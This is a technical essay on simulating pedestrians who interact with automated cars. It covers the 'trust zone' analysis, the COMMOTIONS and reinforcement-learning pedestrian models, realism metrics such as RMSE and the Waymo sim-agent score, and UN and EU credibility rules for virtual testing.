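If stepping out saves a pedestrian 5 s and being crowded by the car bothers her about as much as losing 10 s, the car must crowd every second person who steps out to deter her. If crowding bothers her only as much as losing 3 s, she will step out even if it happens every time. Crowding therefore deters people only if they mind it a good deal, so the discomfort can't be very mild. The effect may also wear off, because part of the discomfort presumably comes from thinking the car might not stop, and regular pedestrians would learn that it always does.

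The penalty may also fall on the wrong people, because software can see that somebody is in the way but can't easily tell a teenager who is playing with the car from an old man who needs 12 seconds to cross. A rule that makes the car creep towards both of them is the bullying that designers are supposed to prevent.

The top row of the table suggests a different answer. If people value their safety in millions of seconds, a tiny risk is enough to deter them, plausibly smaller than the risk that a sensor misses them or that a wet road lengthens the stop. The argument for deliberate collisions assumes a car that is perfectly safe, and no such car exists. Camara and Fox's own work on trust describes one reason. For a car travelling at speed $v$, they define two distances:

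$$d_{crash} = v\,t_c + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad d_{escape} = v\,t_p + w\,\frac{v}{u}.$$

Here $t_c$ and $t_p$ are the reaction times of the car and the pedestrian, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, $g$ is gravity, $w$ is the car's width and $u$ is the walking speed. If a pedestrian enters the car's path when the car is closer than $d_{crash}$, neither can prevent a collision. If the car is farther away than $d_{escape}$, she can get clear without help. In the trust zone between these distances, she depends on the car to brake.

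The trust zone runs from about 9 m to 17.5 m ahead of a car that is 2 m wide and travelling at 30 km/h, assuming a walking speed of 1.25 m/s, reaction times of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7. The car covers those 8.5 m in about one second. Nobody can safely exploit a car nearer than 9 m, and a person who steps out when it is more than 17.5 m away is only accepting a gap in traffic. Taking advantage of the car at this speed therefore requires good timing and nerve. A car that has already slowed or stopped is easier to exploit, because it threatens nobody and one person after another can walk in front of it.

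Designers can make a car harder to take advantage of without threatening anyone. The car can hold a steady speed while people at the kerb show no sign of crossing, so that it does not stop for those who were going to wait. Once it has stopped, it can move off promptly when its path is clear. Designers can also adjust its assertiveness through social value orientation (SVO), the weight the car gives to the pedestrian's outcome relative to its own. Robotaxi companies have already been making their cars more assertive. How assertive a car needs to be depends on how often people take advantage of it.

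### How often people take advantage

The experiment that most resembles Millard-Ball's scenario is a virtual-reality game. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) had 36 people deliver pizza across a busy street. They could cross in a gap of about three seconds between two groups of cars, or wait until all the traffic had passed. In urgent trials, only those who crossed early earned a bonus point. The researchers told everyone beforehand that automated cars always yield, while human drivers might not.

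Participants crossed in about 73% of trials when the next car was automated and 26% when a person was driving it. In part of the game, they could also gesture to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. In encounters where the risk was about equal, the difference disappeared, with 71% crossing in front of automated cars and 72% in front of human drivers. This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes many trials based on what participants did in them. Still, it suggests that people responded to the certainty of being safe, whoever was driving.

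A virtual police officer also made people much less likely to cross. In the equal-risk encounters, 81% crossed when they were alone and 36% when the officer was there, although the officer caught people only half the time and the penalty was a lost delivery. A mother and child waiting at the kerb had no clear effect overall. These results give little support to the hope that manners alone will protect the cars, but they show that the deterrent need not come from the car. The participants were young, averaging 25, and found the cartoonish street rather unrealistic. The instructions had also told them things that real pedestrians would have to find out for themselves.

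People on a real street were harder to classify. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, studied four driverless shuttle pods in a shared space in Greenwich, London. The pods travelled at 15 km/h with a steward on board. In a survey before the trial, 267 local people rated automated and human-driven vehicles as about equally risky for pedestrians. Observers then recorded 66 people crossing near a pod and 264 people on foot or on bicycles passing one along the same path.

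When a pod approached head-on, 95% of people moved aside, and 73% did so when it came from behind. Only one person clearly bullied a pod, a young man who deliberately stayed in front of it and then swore at it. Hulse concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction was not borne out. People's behaviour at crossings makes this less certain. Of the 66 people there, 48% crossed in front of the pod and 89% did not wait for it to pass, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of ordinary vehicles. The pods' low speed could explain the difference, as could the different places and traffic in the earlier studies, but people may also have already felt they could take advantage of the pods.

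The most precise figures are also the least direct, because they come from simulated pedestrians. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these pedestrians yielded in 46% of avoidance events with automated vehicles and 37% with human-driven ones. The researchers trained one model on 411 risky encounters with automated vehicles and another on 2,404 with human-driven ones, all from the Argoverse 2 traffic recordings. The models then generated 29,934 encounters of each kind.

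The "automated vehicle" in those recordings is the car that carried the recording equipment. Pedestrians may have taken it for a self-driving car because of its sensors, but the label does not establish whether a person or software was driving. In the simulations, vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so a vehicle that "yielded" to a simulated pedestrian was only braking as it had in the original recording.

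The difference between 46% and 37% may partly reflect vehicle and pedestrian speeds. When the vehicle was fast and the pedestrian slow, pedestrians yielded slightly less often to the automated vehicle (74%) than to human-driven ones (78%). In the original recordings, real people in risky encounters walked more slowly near the sensor car (1.08 m/s on average) than near other vehicles (1.28 m/s). This hints at caution, but it may have other causes, such as the way the sensor car was moving.

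Neither the Greenwich observers nor the Argoverse recordings followed the same pedestrians for months, so they cannot show whether people gradually learn to take advantage. A robotaxi company whose cars use the same streets every day could find out by counting how often people step out inside the trust zone, where only the car's braking protects them, and checking whether the rate rises from month to month.

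## Choosing a simulated pedestrian and checking its realism

A company with cars already on the street can observe how people respond to them, but it needs simulated pedestrians to test a new yielding rule before anyone encounters it. A crude simulated pedestrian is enough to test whether the car detects a person and stops. To test whether early, gentle braking persuades people to cross, the company needs one whose decision to cross depends on how the car brakes, and many simulated pedestrians don't make such a decision.

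### Six kinds of simulated pedestrian

Replaying a recording takes the least effort, but the recorded pedestrian cannot react to the car being tested, so replay cannot be used to test yielding. A designer who tuned the braking on thousands of recordings would conclude that braking early wastes time, because the recorded pedestrians never set off sooner in response. Replay is still useful for testing sensors and for simulating the moments before a pedestrian could have responded to the car.

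A scripted walker follows simple rules. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the tester gives the built-in walker a destination and a top speed. The simulator moves it along a path and makes it avoid anything that comes close. As Wang and colleagues at Leeds point out, this walker does not predict how vehicles will move or model the decision to cross. It also behaves the same way every time, so it has no nervous or impatient versions.

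Social-force models, which go back to work by Helbing and Molnár in 1995, treat a walker as a particle that forces push around:

$$\frac{d\mathbf v}{dt}=\frac{\mathbf v_0-\mathbf v}{t_r}+\sum_j \mathbf f_j.$$

The first term pulls the walker's velocity $\mathbf v$ back towards its preferred velocity $\mathbf v_0$ over a time $t_r$. Each $\mathbf f_j$ pushes the walker away from a nearby person, wall or vehicle. The method takes little computation and gives plausible movement through crowds. It does less well at a kerb, because the basic equation does not include a comparison of the car's arrival time with the time the walker needs to cross.

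Adversarial pedestrians are designed to create dangerous situations. Muktadir and Whitehead's jaywalker (2022) switches between hazardous behaviours according to rules, while Yang and colleagues trained their "suicidal pedestrian" (2023) to collide with automated cars. Such pedestrians can expose faults that would take years to appear in ordinary traffic. They can also cause unavoidable collisions by stepping out too close for the car to stop. Testers have to restrict when the pedestrian may step out, or the collisions reveal little about the car.

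Learned models are neural networks trained on recorded traffic to continue a scene plausibly. They often divide movement into short standard pieces and predict the next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Companies use these models to train and evaluate driving software. Developers also build world models, which are networks that generate the whole scene and sometimes the camera images. A pedestrian in such a scene may look natural but still ignore the car's braking.

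Drivers brake for people who step out, and people step out because drivers brake, so a network trained on recordings can learn that the two go together without learning who responds to whom. Recordings also contain few near misses. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 336 risky encounters that drones had filmed at intersections, then continued its training in CARLA. They generated 198,157 new episodes, but the evidence about how people behave still comes from the 336 filmed encounters.

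Researchers build cognitive models by using psychology to describe how a person sees, judges and decides, then checking whether the model produces realistic crossing behaviour. A tester can inspect each step, but extending such a model to a new kind of street takes a lot of work. A related approach gives a simulated pedestrian human limits and uses reinforcement learning to find its behaviour.

| Kind | What determines its movement | What it can test | Main weakness |
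|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | What one person did | Sensors and detection | Never responds to the car |
| Scripted walker | A destination, a speed and simple avoidance | Basic detection and stopping | Does not decide whether to cross |
| Social-force model | A pull towards the goal and pushes from obstacles | Driving near crowds | Does not judge gaps in traffic |
| Adversarial pedestrian | Rules or training aimed at danger | Emergency braking | Behaves as few people do |
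| Learned model | Patterns in recorded traffic | Ordinary traffic with many people | Has seen few near misses |
| Cognitive model | A theory of seeing, judging and deciding | Yielding and gap acceptance at a crossing | Covers few kinds of scene |

The choice of simulated pedestrian for tuning how a car yields is mainly between learned and cognitive models. The Leeds team used a cognitive model, COMMOTIONS, for the braking tests in the opening example.

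### How the COMMOTIONS model works

*Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents a model built to explain five behaviours. Drivers sometimes speed up to deny a pedestrian priority, or brake harder than they need to and stop short to encourage her to cross. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is yielding, and also in front of one that is not. They often set off before a yielding car has stopped. The model can simulate either the driver or the pedestrian. When simulating the pedestrian, it repeats the following steps up to 40 times per simulated second.

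It begins with a noisy look at the car. People judge distance along the ground partly from how far below the horizon something appears, and a small error in that angle becomes a large error in distance when the car is far away. Wang and colleagues write out the formula in their own later model. For a car almost straight ahead at distance $d$, with eye height $h$ and an angular error of typical size $\nu$, the error in position is about

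$$\sigma=d\left(1-\frac{h}{d\,\tan\!\left(\arctan\frac{h}{d}+\nu\right)}\right).$$

Take an eye height of 1.6 m and an invented angular error of 0.01 radians, just over half a degree. The error is then 0.6 m for a car 10 m away, 3.4 m at 25 m and 12 m at 50 m. At 30 km/h, 12 m is 1.4 s of the car's TTA. (Markkula and colleagues also tried versions in which the error stays the same at every distance.)

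A single look is not much use, so the model combines successive looks with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. The filter gives a range of plausible positions and speeds. The model draws a position and speed at random from that range and acts as though they were correct.

The model then values each small change in walking speed that the pedestrian could make. For every option it imagines two futures, one in which she passes before the car and one in which she passes after it. At each moment in those futures she collects

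$$K=k_g v-k_{dv}v^2-k_{da}a^2,$$

where $v$ is her speed and $a$ her acceleration. Progress earns reward, while fast walking and sudden changes cost effort. With no car around, the best steady speed is $k_g/2k_{dv}$, which sets her normal pace. Rewards that come sooner count for more. The formula has no penalty for being hit, and the model avoids collisions without one, because getting across ahead of a close car would take an expensive sprint.

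How good an option is depends on what the driver will do, which the model works out from two kinds of evidence. One is what would pay the driver, given what the pedestrian does. The other is how well the car's observed movement fits each possibility. If the evidence that the car will yield exceeds the evidence that it won't by $E$, the estimated probability of yielding is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-E}}.$$

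The model weights the value of each option by these probabilities. It does not act on the result at once, because the estimates are noisy. It keeps a running average that gradually forgets old values, and changes what the pedestrian is doing only when another action has built up a lead larger than a threshold $c$. If stepping out has a steady advantage $D$ over waiting, and the running average takes a time $T$ to respond, she sets off after

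$$t=T\ln\frac{D}{D-c}.$$

An example with invented values shows the last steps together. Stepping out is worth 0.6 if the car yields and −1 if it doesn't, and waiting is worth 0.1 either way. $T$ is 0.5 s and $c$ is 0.1.

| Evidence for yielding, $E$ | Probability of yielding | Advantage of stepping out | When she sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.30 | Never |
| 1 | 73% | 0.07 | Never |
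| 1.2 | 77% | 0.13 | After 0.7 s |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | After 0.2 s |

In the second row, stepping out is already the better choice, but its advantage is too small to reach the threshold. In the full model, noise would sometimes push her over it. The same shortfall may explain why some simulated pedestrians never move, a fault that Markkula and colleagues attribute largely to their formula for accumulating evidence.

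Two simulated people can behave differently because the model gives them different settings, such as how noisy their vision is or how quickly they respond. The same person can also behave differently on two identical occasions, because the noise varies from run to run. Passing one test with one simulated individual is therefore very weak evidence that a car drives acceptably around pedestrians. In their comparison with CARLA's walker, the Leeds team drew five individuals for each TTA and ran each of them four times.

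### Evidence for the COMMOTIONS model

Markkula and colleagues built simpler versions of the model to find out which parts it needed. In a version that looked only half a second ahead, simulated pedestrians hesitated in front of yielding cars and set off before the cars stopped, but none of the other three behaviours appeared. Adding an estimate of the other party's intentions made pedestrians in some versions hesitate in front of a car that was not yielding. Simulated drivers stopped short or sped up only in versions that accounted for both outcomes further ahead and the effect of an agent's own action on the other party's choice. In those versions, a driver brakes harder because that makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who then gets out of the way sooner.

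The versions that managed this no longer hesitated at gaps, but adding noise to their vision made them hesitate again. Crossing looks slightly better to a pedestrian who thinks the car is half a second farther away than it is, but it may look disastrous if she thinks the car is half a second nearer. Errors of equal size in both directions therefore lower the average value of crossing, so she slows down. Adding the same noise directly to the values, after the judgement, did not produce the hesitation.

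The researchers then compared the model with people in two experiments. The first had 60 people and 7,200 trials in the Leeds projection room, with the same speeds and gaps as the two-car experiment described earlier. Only versions of the model with both the Kalman filter and evidence accumulation reproduced the early and late peaks in crossing times. The researchers used this result to help select the final model, so it is not an independent test of that model.

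The second experiment linked the projection room to a driving simulator so that 32 pedestrians and 32 drivers could meet in pairs on the same virtual street, for 1,280 encounters. The pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction when the car was between 3 and 7 s away, with or without a zebra crossing. The researchers ran the model in the same conditions without fitting it to the results. The model predicted well how the time gap and the zebra crossing affected who went first.

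The test covered only that outcome, not how close the pedestrian and car came or how hard the driver braked. The pedestrians were aged 19 to 34, and each encounter involved one person and one car on a straight road. Before making the comparison, the researchers also removed simulated individuals who got stuck. Markkula and colleagues say their scenarios cover very little of real traffic, and they found that their simulated drivers accelerated to assert their priority less than real drivers do.

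The model also can't directly estimate risk, because its simulated individuals are combinations of settings that reproduced known behaviours in simulation, and nobody measured those settings on a representative group of people. If 10 out of 100 simulated individuals have a near miss with a car, this shows that plausible pedestrians could have one, but not that 10% of the people on a real street would.

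### How a low error can hide the wrong behaviour

Developers of learned models usually report how far the predicted path is from the recorded one. A common measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It is easy to compute, but it can give a good score to behaviour that no human would show.

RMSE can favour a less realistic pedestrian model. Suppose that half of the people at a kerb step out and are 2.5 m into the road two seconds later, while the other half stay where they are. A model that puts everybody 1.25 m into the road, in front of the car, has an RMSE of 1.25 m, although none of the real people are there. A model in which each person is equally likely to cross or wait matches how often people cross, but its RMSE is 1.77 m because it often predicts the wrong choice for a particular person.

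In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) found a milder version of this problem with cars on two American highways. They gave three models 3 s of recorded driving and had them predict the next 5 s. All three predicted almost perfectly which of two merging cars would go first. The model with the lowest RMSE at the end of the prediction (4.5 m, against 5.6 and 6.2 m for the others) also predicted the fewest lane changes by drivers near a merging car. Drivers make some of these lane changes as a courtesy, to let the merging car in. The cars in all three models' predictions generally came within 0.3 m of other vehicles more often than human drivers did.

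Even for the human drivers, the evidence of courtesy is weak. On one highway, they changed lanes significantly more often when a conflict was coming in only one of the five time windows, and on the other highway they did so in none. The data also included no pedestrians. But averaging works the same way for pedestrian behaviour, and the finding that models with similar errors can behave differently does not depend on courtesy alone.

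### Checking for known behaviour

A more direct check is to list what people are known to do and see whether the simulated pedestrian does it. Wang and colleagues at Aalto University compiled ten such behaviours:

- Before crossing, people hesitate, and they accept shorter gaps after a long wait. They accept more gaps when the car's TTA is longer, and, at the same TTA, when the car is faster. They respond sooner to a yielding car that approaches slowly or stops farther back.
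- Once in the road, they may turn back to the kerb, or run or step back to avoid a collision.
- On roads with several lanes, they cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy.

The Aalto team counted all ten behaviors in its own model, four in an earlier cognitive model by the Leeds team, three in CARLA's walker, and none in the "suicidal pedestrian". Because the Aalto team also chose the list, another team might have scored its model differently. One of the ten, the response to a car that stops farther back, also rests on the weak evidence discussed earlier.

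A tick doesn't show how large an effect is, so the tester should compare numbers. In the Leeds experiment, acceptance of a 4 s gap rose by 14 percentage points between 25 and 35 mph. Twenty simulated crossings at each speed are too few to confirm that difference, because chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 16 points. With 400 at each speed, the typical shift is 3.5 points. Simulated crossings take very little computing, so there is rarely a good reason to run only 20.

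### Comparing whole distributions

The best-known comparison of simulated and real traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each entry receives the start of a recorded scene and must continue it for 8 s. *ECoSim* (2026) reports up to 128 road users per scene and 32 different continuations. The scoring program then estimates how probable the real continuation was from the spread of the simulated ones.

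It does this separately for several measures, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) divides into three groups: speed, acceleration and turning; collisions and closeness to other road users; and position on the road. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a weighted average of these measures gives a realism score between 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions. The 2025 version added a measure of traffic-light violations.

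Researchers were still using the 2025 leaderboard in July 2026. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a model near the top, and 0.7145 for its own model. That model lets a tester adjust how its road users behave, which the higher-scoring imitation models do not. A tester who wants the car to meet more hurried pedestrians might reasonably prefer it.

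A high score is weak evidence that the simulated pedestrians respond properly to yielding. The score compares each simulation with what happened after the recorded driver's actions, so it does not measure how people would respond to a car that brakes differently. It also covers only eight seconds. In the opening example, the car that braked gently stopped 9.6 s after the start, so the scoring would have ended before then, perhaps with the pedestrian still at the kerb.

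The challenge also leaves out some road users. It favours those with long, complete recordings, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), which proposes extra checks on everyone who moves. People who appear suddenly from behind a parked van are probably among the most likely to be left out.

The realism score also does not always agree with simpler measures of good behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human data scored 0.755. Agents that had learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725, but collided less and completed more of their tasks. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the reward in training, which may well improve the simulation but means the score is no longer an independent check on it.

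For yielding, distributions that describe the encounter itself are more useful to compare: when people set off, how often they accept each gap, and the post-encroachment time (PET). The tester should compare these separately for early and late braking, because a model can match the overall spread of crossing times while responding to the braking in the opposite way to real pedestrians.

### Asking human judges

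Realism can also be checked with a Turing test, in which people watch real and simulated encounters and try to tell them apart. When Pu and colleagues ran one, judges could not distinguish their model's evasive movements from those of real people. The model's paths were also on average 7 cm from the recorded ones, and its conflicts and responses had statistically similar distributions to the real ones.

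Judges are good at noticing when a simulated pedestrian slides sideways or turns too sharply, which averages may not reveal. But they see only one encounter at a time. A simulated woman who crosses in front of a fast car looks perfectly normal, and judges can't tell that she would have crossed just as often in the model if the car had been slower.

Judges may also fail to tell simulated pedestrians from real ones because the test was too small. If they can pick out the simulation 60% of the time, a test with 100 independent judgements will miss this about half the time.

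### What regulators require

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence for an automated car if the manufacturer shows that the simulation can be trusted, which they call a credibility assessment. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria".

The rules are not yet fully in place. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, No. 185, on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A parallel global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing and a documented safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules. Simulation therefore cannot replace track or real-world testing.

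Officials are still working out how to judge a simulation's credibility. A draft guidance document on the subject was on the agenda of a working group that met in Sydney in October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that separate talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules have not yet settled the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty or the safety margins.

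The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has been in force in the European Union since 2022 and includes criteria for assessing a manufacturer's results from virtual toolchains, the linked programs that make up a simulation. Its annexes cover what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and code are, what skills its users need, and whether it suits its purpose.

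The questions about accuracy and purpose are the hard ones for a simulated pedestrian. A manufacturer using COMMOTIONS could cite the 1,280 paired encounters as evidence about young adults at a simple crossing. However good the rest of the simulation was, the manufacturer would need other evidence for a child between parked cars.

This may soon matter for more vehicles. Under the 2022 scheme, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that limit with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. In one of the required tests, an object crosses in front of the moving car so that a collision is likely. A scripted walker or a dummy on a track is enough for that test, but neither would show whether a person walking back to her own car could tell that the self-parking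 car was giving way.

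## Training a simulated pedestrian with human limits

COMMOTIONS required modellers to write out each step of a pedestrian's thinking, from the first glance at the car to the threshold for setting off. With reinforcement learning, the modeller specifies only what a person can see, how she can move and what she is trying to achieve, and training finds the behaviour. This approach assumes bounded optimality, which means that people act as well as they can given limited sight, attention and movement. If that holds and the modeller has the limits right, a policy trained to do its best within them should cross a road much as people do, perhaps even on streets the modeller never considered.

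### Crossing with perfect eyesight

The clearest evidence for modeling human limits comes from removing them from the simulated pedestrian. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) describes an early version in which the pedestrian could only go or wait. In a fuller version, Wang and colleagues trained agents on the button-pressing task that 20 people had done in virtual-reality headsets. The agent chose whether to go or wait ten times a second. It earned 20 points for getting across, minus a small penalty for time, and lost 20 if the car hit it.

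An agent that knew the car's exact position and speed crossed at the start of every trial in which it could do so safely. This is the best possible policy for this reward, but people don't behave this way. Across the 14 types of approach, the agent's average crossing times differed from people's by 2.90 s. Giving the agent imprecise eyesight cut the difference to 1.30 s. Giving it a dislike of looming instead, through a penalty that grows as the TTA shrinks, cut it to 0.94 s. With both, the difference was 0.34 s, and only this version reproduced all four effects the researchers were looking for: those of TTA and speed on gap acceptance, and those of speed and stopping distance on crossing in front of a yielding car. The researchers fitted two settings to each person, but a single pair for all 20 people did almost as well (0.36 s).

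The effect of speed on gap acceptance is the most interesting of the four, because it appeared only in the versions with imprecise eyesight, and nobody had written it into them. The researchers can't fully explain it. Their best guess is that, for the same time gap, estimates of a slow car's TTA are more scattered, so the agent does better by being cautious. Part of that scatter may come from how they set up the agent's first impression of the car, which has the same spread of speeds for every car. With a 4.6 s gap, underestimating the speed by 1 m/s adds 0.8 s to the estimated TTA of a car at 25 km/h but only 0.4 s at 50 km/h. If so, the effect is partly due to a modelling choice, not just to imprecise eyesight.

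Agents with blurrier vision crossed slightly sooner on average than agents with fairly sharp vision, presumably because they could no longer tell when waiting would help. A tester who wants a cautious pedestrian with poor sight therefore can't get one just by increasing the blur.

The Leeds group next let the simulated pedestrian choose a new speed at every step and penalized it for the effort. Wang and colleagues compared this model with an experiment that had found 19 statistically significant effects on when people crossed and how fast they walked. The model reproduced 13 of them with limits on both sight and movement, four with only the sight limits, and five with only the movement limits. It crossed less at night, as people did, but this success is less convincing because the researchers had fitted separate eyesight settings for day and night, and those settings showed no clear relation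 to how often it crossed. In preliminary tests, the model could not easily capture the differences between younger and older people.

### From a glance to a step

All these simulated pedestrians faced one or two cars in a single lane. In September 2026, Ruofeng Wang and colleagues at Aalto University published a model that handles several lanes and dozens of vehicles in CARLA. It also lets the pedestrian change its decision partway across. (The Leeds papers are by a different Wang, Yueyang Wang.)

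The pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and only within 70 m. It estimates their distance by how far below the horizon they appear, with a typical angular error of 0.1. The Aalto team gives no unit, but if the error is in radians, as in the latest Leeds model, it is almost six degrees. By the formula used for COMMOTIONS, a single distance estimate would then typically be off by 4 m for a car 10 m away, 15 m at 25 m and 38 m at 50 m.

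A Kalman filter makes up for some of this by combining looks. It predicts where the car should be by now from its estimated speed and acceleration, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new look. The fraction is

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the squared uncertainty of the prediction and $R$ that of the look. Suppose the filter puts the car 30 m away, give or take 5 m, and a new look with a typical error of 15 m puts it at 20 m. Then $K$ is 25/250, or 0.1, and the estimate moves only to 29 m. This keeps one bad look from sending the pedestrian into the road. It also means that a car that has just begun to brake will seem, for several looks, to be keeping its speed.

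Every 0.3 s, the policy uses these estimates to choose one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s, or step back at 2 m/s. Its other inputs are the pedestrian's speed and lane, the size of the crossing, the distance left and the time elapsed. A change of action takes effect after a variable delay that averages 0.35 s. If a car changes its behavior just after a decision, the pedestrian takes about 0.65 s to respond, even if it sees the change at once. A car at 30 km/h covers 5.4 m in that time.

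The four speeds are plausible except perhaps the last, since few people walk backwards faster than forwards. Testers should watch for simulated pedestrians that avoid a collision by backing away from a car when a real person would be hit.

### What the pedestrian gains and loses

The reward function has seven parts.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian reaches the other side | +40 |
| A vehicle hits the pedestrian | −120 |
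| Each 0.1 s that passes | −0.02 |
| A vehicle comes within 3 m without hitting | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

The last row is reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour thought to be helpful. It adds up to 5 points over a full crossing and lets the policy start learning before it has ever reached the far side. The near-miss and effort penalties are meant to make the behaviour more realistic.

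The simulated pedestrian loses 0.2 points a second, so a near miss is as bad as 15 s of waiting. As the Aalto team describes it, the near-miss penalty doesn't depend on whether the vehicle is moving. A pedestrian who walks in front of a car that has stopped 2.5 m away to let them cross could therefore lose as many points as one who jumps clear of a speeding van.

The simulated pedestrian scores 160 points less if a car hits it than if it gets across. That difference is equivalent to 800 s, so the pedestrian would give up about 13 minutes to avoid a certain collision, far less than the millions of seconds that Soni and Fox would expect in real traffic.

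The training method lowers the price further. It maximises a discounted total, in which each step into the future shrinks a reward by 1%. If a step is one 0.3 s decision, a wait of 5 s shrinks the 40 points for crossing to 33.8, on top of the 1 point charged for time. Leaving out the small terms and the crossing time, which is the same either way, a pedestrian with a probability $p$ of being hit if it goes now does equally well by going and by waiting 5 s for a safe gap when

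$$40(1-p)-120p=33.8-1,\qquad p\approx 4.5\%.$$

Under the best-scoring policy, the simulated pedestrian would thus accept a roughly 4.5% chance of being hit to save five seconds. That figure rises to about 10% if the discount applies every 0.1 s, and falls to 0.6% without discounting. The discount matters much more here than the time penalty the modellers deliberately set, and somebody reading only the list of rewards would miss it.

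Wang and colleagues trained the policy on the marked crossings of one CARLA town, with 35 to 45 vehicles whose target speeds ranged from 20 to 50 km/h. Each episode started at a randomly chosen crossing and lasted at most 60 s. They set drivers not to yield to pedestrians, so that the policy could not rely on yielding. Cars still slowed for each other, queues and traffic lights, but the pedestrian could not see the lights.

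### Ten behaviours, in the right direction

The researchers then checked the simulated pedestrian for the ten human behaviours on their list. They ran 6,000 episodes in ordinary simulated traffic to test for hesitation, turning back, evasive movement and crossing lane by lane. For gap acceptance and yielding, they set up controlled approaches with 100 trials each. In every case they judged that the pedestrian's behaviour changed in the same direction as people's, but the match is mostly limited to direction. Crossing times differed even where they could plot them against data from the 20 people in headsets, partly because the simulated pedestrian started from a different place and the simulated cars did not hold a steady speed.

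The controlled tests, which varied the car's TTA, speed and stopping distance, are the most convincing. Several of the other results partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They classed traffic as light if no more than two vehicles passed near the crossing during an episode, and as heavy if at least eight did. But an episode lasts until the pedestrian gets across, is hit or runs out of time. On a street where a car passes every six seconds, a pedestrian who crosses at once meets one car and is recorded in light traffic, while one who hesitates for a minute meets ten and is recorded in heavy traffic. Hesitation was therefore bound to look more common in heavy traffic, even if traffic had no effect on it. The reported odds of hesitating rise 11.7-fold from each density level to the next, but without a count of vehicles per minute, nobody can tell how much of that increase is real.

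The same problem affects turning back (odds up 2.8-fold per level) and interrupted crossings (2.3-fold), since both make an episode longer. Running increased only 1.1-fold. The researchers count this as a confirmed trend, although it meets a looser standard of significance than the usual 5%.

The test of impatience has a different flaw. The researchers offered the pedestrian the same gap repeatedly and plotted the share of trials in which it had already accepted one. That share would rise even if the pedestrian never became less patient. With a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap, it would have accepted one by the tenth gap in 65% of trials. The researchers should have tested whether a pedestrian that had refused nine gaps was more likely to accept the tenth than it had been to accept the first.

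The simulated pedestrian is likely to show some real impatience, because elapsed time is one of the policy's inputs and the episode ends after a minute. A poor gap at 55 s may be the last chance to earn 40 points. Because this impatience comes from the time limit, unlike a person's, lengthening the episodes might make the simulated pedestrian more patient.

Wang and colleagues say that these behaviours emerge from the limits and the reward, without being engineered separately. That is fair about the timing, since nobody programmed when the pedestrian should turn back. But it can turn back because the modellers, knowing that people do this, included stepping back among its four actions. Unlike the Leeds group, they also did not train versions with individual limits or rewards removed, so the results don't show which ones matter.

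### One crossing in thirteen ends in a collision

The pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3% of 10,000 episodes, failed to cross within the minute in 10.2%, and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. CARLA's built-in walker collided in 23.3% of 2,000 runs in the same traffic. The Aalto team concludes that its model still collides more than real people do but is much closer to human data than CARLA's walker.

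Even with the improvement, the simulated pedestrian is hit far more often than real pedestrians are. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) studied 2,000 crossing places in 30 American cities, all without traffic lights or stop signs on the main road. Together they had about 467,000 crossings a day and 229 pedestrian crashes in an average of 4.7 years, or roughly 0.3 crashes per million crossings. The rate was 75,000 per million for the simulated pedestrian and 233,000 for the walker.

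The comparison is rough because the American figures come from police reports and include crossings with no car nearby. But even if only one real crossing in a thousand involved a car close enough to matter, the simulated rate would still be about 260 times too high. Outperforming the walker is also weak evidence, since the walker makes no decision about when to cross. A comparison with COMMOTIONS or one of the Leeds learners on a simple crossing would have been more informative.

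The collisions probably happen partly because drivers don't give way, and because the pedestrian can't see that the drivers have a green light and judges distance very badly. The reward matters too, since even a perfectly trained policy would accept a collision risk of several per cent to save a few seconds. A larger penalty for collisions might reduce them, or it might produce a pedestrian that never leaves the kerb. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of each reward term to future work.

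The 7.5% matters when testing a car because, if the car hits this pedestrian in one run out of 20, that may reflect the pedestrian's recklessness more than the car's driving. The tester has to check whether the car had time to stop before each collision. Comparing two versions of a car against the same pedestrian is more reliable, provided that the changes to the car don't merely suit that pedestrian's peculiar habits.

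### New streets and more considerate drivers

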